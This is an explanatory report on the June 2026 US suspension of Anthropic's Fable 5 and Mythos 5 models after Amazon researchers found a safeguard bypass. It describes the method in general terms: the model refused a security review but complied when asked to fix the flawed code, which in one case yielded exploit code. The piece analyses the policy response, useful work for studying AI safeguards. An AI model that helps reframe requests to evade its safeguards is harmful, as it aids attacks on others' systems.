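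Unlearning can still cover a gap that filtering leaves. O'Brien and colleagues took their filtered models and applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The combined models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, and they held up better against several other attacks. None withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the hazardous text.

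## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It offered Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to everyone and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government imposed an export control on both, and Anthropic switched them off for nearly three weeks.

### Before the launch

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's hacking models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to 12 American partners in April and then to about 40 more US software companies, and that the government later approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. According to the Washington Post, these included a South Korean telecommunications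 company that officials suspected of having ties to China, and this damaged their trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected. US and British government testers had also helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

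### The bypass and the order

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

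Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

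Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff in California, could use either model.

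Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days. Older Claude models stayed online.

### The government's case

Anthropic had said for months that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from the same abilities, and researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards within days. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

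David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version in a post that Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said they then imposed the control reluctantly and hoped to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

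One official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

Another concern was officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The evidence for this suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it when they discussed the bypass.

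In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks rather than on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

The government's best argument is that a pause can be undone, unlike the theft of a capability. If officials could not tell on 12 June how far the bypass went, it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 while someone investigated.

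### The critics' case

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed that no other outside expert had read it. She concluded that the researchers had not really bypassed anything, because Fable 5 had only found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repair, as defenders need a model to do. Any attempt to remove this behaviour, she argued, would make the model worse at defence, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models beyond the reach of US orders.

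Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They thought Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. The order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, for example, which offered similar abilities.

Other critics objected to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours more scrutiny of AI, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of models, but wanted clear rules that apply to every company. He also asked whether hostility to Anthropic had motivated the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have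 to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that a rule treating one such weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted this done under a law with a transparent procedure.

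### How much the bypass unlocked

This dispute depends largely on what an attacker could have gained. Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same flaws. Eight models in total could write the one exploit, including Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the open letter also named commercial and open-source models that could do the same work. On this evidence, the material in the Amazon report added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

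However, strong and weak models can both find easy flaws, so the tests don't show what the same technique would have got out of Fable 5 with harder code. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access to only one borderline behaviour and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Although the Commerce Department imposed the order because of the safeguards, Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the department's own testing centre, found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong.

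Anthropic's first statement described only minor flaws that were already public, and did not mention the exploit. This omission partly supports officials' complaint that the company was dismissing the report. But it justifies a pause of a few days much better than one of nearly three weeks.

### A new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would block unreported techniques.

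The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish the number. Luta Security's Moussouris pointed out in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the organisations that need this help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

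Anthropic later relaxed its rules on finding flaws, so Fable 5.1 openly does most of what Amazon's researchers had to coax Fable 5 into doing. The June classifier therefore looks more like a condition for getting the model back online than a lasting improvement in safety.

### Lifting the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no developer can provide.

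On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because officials could check a hundred or so organisations, but not the millions of people who might open a Fable account.

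Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others report them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

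Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. Besides providing the early access, staff and computing power it promised for government testing, it will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It will share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and help write a voluntary security standard for all leading developers. It has also set up a public channel for submitting jailbreaks and a team to monitor the main channels for outside reports day and night.

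Most of these promises would be worth having even without an export order, especially the one about jailbreaks, since the trouble began when officials heard about a bypass from someone other than Anthropic. But the specific terms remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has kept them. The firm also notes that Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if it thinks Anthropic has broken them.

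### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

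OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It agreed to a restricted release and gave around 20 companies access on 26 June, the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The White House cleared a general release after more testing, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives the launch date as 9 July.

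| Model | What the government did | Who had access during the restriction | When access widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence three days after launch | Nobody | 1 July, for everyone |
| Mythos 5 | Required a licence three days after launch | Nobody until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations | After 30 June, for other vetted partners in stages |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release before launch | About 20 companies | 9 July, for everyone |

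The request did far less damage than the order because nobody yet relied on GPT-5.6 in their work, and some defenders had access to it from the first day. The request also came before the model could do any harm.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but a competitor's two best models had just been suspended. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they ignored the voluntary review in the June executive order. Because a company that refuses the review risks an export order, the process is close to a government licence, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

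### What each tool did

Fable 5's safeguards were the tool that failed, though only slightly. They blocked a direct request to look for security flaws but allowed much the same work when the researchers asked for repairs. Better training can reduce such mistakes but probably can't eliminate them, because a defender and an attacker may send the same code with the same words. They differ in whether they have any right to access the system that runs the code, which a classifier can't determine from the conversation alone.

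Vetted access can supply some of this missing information, and nothing in the Amazon report was evidence against it. Mythos partners already had permission to do what the bypass allowed. The order still cut them off, and American defenders went two weeks without the strongest model for finding flaws in their own systems. If officials distrusted particular partners, they could have asked Anthropic to remove them, as they had with a telecommunications company a few weeks earlier.

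Because the models were hosted, Anthropic could recall them more completely than makers of most physical products can recall theirs. The shutdown came less than five hours after Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic could later give every user the new classifier at once. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could search for other people who had used the same technique.

The export control was much too blunt because it restricted access by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is a criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have cut off a British hospital while letting an American extortionist keep using Fable 5. The order also relied on a disputed claim that using a hosted model counts as exporting it.

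The suspension also hurt US allies. The EU got access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians in France and Britain took the suspension as a reason to depend less on American AI. If their countries turn to open-weight models instead, the US government will have less control over misuse than it had before.

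The government could have issued a narrower order, telling Anthropic to route code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. This would have inconvenienced programmers for two weeks, but everyone else would have kept the model, and the reported bypass would have stopped working. Such an order would need officials who understand the safeguards and a law that covers unsafe releases. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement because that was what he could use under export law.

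### If the weights had been public

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the Amazon bypass would hardly have mattered, because anyone with enough hardware would in effect have had Mythos 5.

By 12 June it would also have been too late to act. At the download rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, people would have downloaded the weights about 300,000 times in those three days. A much larger model would attract fewer downloads, but, as Reddie notes, nobody can contain the distribution of published weights in practice. Lutnick could have written to Anthropic, but the company could not have switched off other people's copies or added a classifier to them, and it would have had no records of who was using them.

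Defenders would have been better off in one respect, since no government could have taken the model from them for nineteen days. But attackers would have had the same model from the first day, whereas Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start.

The government's only real opportunity to act would have come before publication, as it did with GPT-5.6. Its testers would have had to measure what the model could do with the safeguards removed.

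Kimi K2.7 is a small example of how little an order can do once a model has been published. It found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it throughout the suspension.
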